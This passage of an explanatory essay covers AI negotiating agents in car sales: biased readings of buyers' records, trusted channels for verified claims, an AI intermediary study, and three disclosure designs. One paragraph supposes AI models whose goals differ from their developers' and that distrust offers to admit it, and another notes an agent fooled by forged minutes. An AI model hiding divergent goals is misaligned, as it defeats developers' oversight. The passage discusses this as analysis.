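| A user of AI assistants who had returned plenty | About $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A person who had returned little | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device that had returned little | $5.40 | $7.19 |

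The model that had read about exploitative users sent half as much to a person with a good record when the description said the person used AI assistants. A buyer who sends an agent to negotiate for her might face the same suspicion. Substantial differences remained even when the model was told that the platform had verified a person's record, so proving a record is genuine doesn't ensure that an agent will read it fairly.

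The researchers created these attitudes deliberately, and those of a commercial agent may be much weaker. A second model, OLMo, reproduced most of the main results but not every pattern. Still, a dealership can easily check its own agent by showing it the same record with different descriptions of the buyer. If the price changes, the agent is responding to something other than the buyer's behavior.

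Honest buyers also need a way to make an agent believe them. An AI agent can't easily judge evidence, because people control what it sees and often what it remembers, and developers test agents on made-up customers and forged documents. Trusting everyone can lose an agent's owner money, as happened when Claudius accepted forged board minutes. But an agent that trusts nobody can't reward a buyer for disclosing anything.

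AI companies would have the same difficulty if they wanted to strike deals with their own models, for example by offering a model something in return for admitting that its goals differ from theirs. A model that has been through many staged scenarios has good reason to think the offer is staged too. The company could reserve a particular phrase for honest messages and stop outsiders from using it. It could also promise never to fake such offers and to compensate a model that loses out by trusting it. These promises would be more believable if the company made them publicly and had a record of keeping them.

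A car marketplace could borrow the idea of a reserved phrase by checking the buyer's lender letter itself and sending the result to the dealership's agent through a channel that customers can't write to. The dealership would have to agree not to use that channel for tests, since an agent that had often received fake confirmations through it would have little reason to believe a real one.

### An intermediary that keeps both sides' secrets

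The two sides can avoid showing each other anything sensitive if they both trust a third party with it. Legal scholars use the term "information fiduciary" for someone who receives another person's secrets and has a duty not to use them against that person. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested an AI in this role with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain.

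In half of the experiment, the pair's agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they had agreed, promising confidentiality, and then proposed a revised deal. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted it, which happened in 65 of 75 pairs. People who had used GPT-4.1 as an intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for the others.

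Being open is safer once the price is set. Before then, a buyer who needs the domain for a launch next week should hide her deadline, because the seller could hold out for more. Afterward, she can mention it without risk, since the seller can't raise the price unless she agrees. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment with suppliers who knew which project location their customer preferred. Before the price was set, 42 percent recommended that location, compared with 94 percent of winning suppliers asked afterward.

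Earlier software for improving finished deals had much less success. In one large study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an improvable agreement improved it. Those systems relied on preferences people had stated before the negotiation, and people had to reopen talks to get a better deal. The AI asked people for their current preferences and wrote the new terms itself.

The higher satisfaction may be partly due to the attention people received, because nobody interviewed the comparison group. The experiment also relied on what people said about a fictional sale. More importantly for the hatchback buyer, the intermediary left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms about payment, timing and transfer. It might get her the car by Monday, but if a made-up rival had raised her price by $250, she would still pay the extra money.

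An intermediary could help with that too if it stepped in before she signed. When the agent mentioned another buyer, the intermediary could check the dealership's enquiries and tell her whether that buyer existed, without revealing the buyer's name or offer. It could also use both reservation prices to propose terms. Erdogan and colleagues tried a mediator that proposed terms to maximize the total gain, which either side could refuse. In resource swaps, the mediator achieved nearly the best possible results when it had exact information, whereas agents negotiating directly did better with less detail.

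The main objection is that the intermediary may not be loyal to both sides. Yang and Nyarko discuss an argument by the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen that a company can't serve its users faithfully while it also has a duty to make money for shareholders. Defenders reply that the law often lets one person owe duties to several others. Yang and Nyarko add that their intermediary handled a single sale and made no money from what it learned. A commercial service would be under more pressure, since the dealership might bring it 900 customers a year and the buyer only one.

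### Three workable designs

With **matched summaries**, each side gives the marketplace an audited count of its false statements and broken promises, and the marketplace reveals both counts simultaneously, much as some sites do with two-sided ratings. This suits parties that both bargain often, such as a dealership and a company like CarEdge. Each can build a record of several hundred negotiations, and they have an equal interest in each other's honesty.

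Exchanging track-record summaries works badly for someone who buys a car every four years. Her summary would contain almost nothing, and the dealership might treat a short record as a bad one. If dealerships began to insist on summaries, people would have to let somebody track their private bargains just to buy a car. Two dealers who trade stock with each other could also use the exchange as an excuse to share their prices.

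Both sides can give their secrets to a trusted intermediary, which reveals only the answers they have agreed to share, such as whether a deal is possible or whether another buyer exists. This is useful when sharing a secret, such as an urgent deadline, would help both sides but could let one exploit the other. It also works for people with no track record.

A dishonest dealership could misuse even a yes-or-no answer. If it claimed a reservation price of $11,500 and learned that a deal was possible, then claimed $12,100 and learned that it wasn't, it would know her limit to within $600. The intermediary should accept only one sealed figure from each side for each car. The marketplace should choose the intermediary and pay it the same fee whether or not the car sells, so it has less reason to favor the dealership. A leak from the intermediary would still expose both sides at once.

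Under **one-sided disclosure**, the stronger party, meaning the side that bargains far more often, publishes its agent's honesty record and asks for nothing in return. This suits the ordinary hatchback sale, because the buyer has no useful record to exchange and the dealership can protect itself with a deposit and an inspection of her old car. A marketplace could apply the rule to any agent that handles more than 300 negotiations a year, which is enough to build a useful record. The rule would cover a large shopping agent that haggles with a small dealer, but not the man who sells two used cars a month.

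A dealership could try to stay under the limit by dividing its customers among several agents, so the marketplace should count all negotiations under one dealer's license together. A cutoff based on volume will also sometimes require the weaker side to disclose. A small dealership with 400 negotiations a year would have to disclose to a national rental company that sends a skilled human buyer, even though the rental company has more money, more information and many other places to buy. In such cases, the marketplace could let the dealership ask for a matched summary before showing its own.
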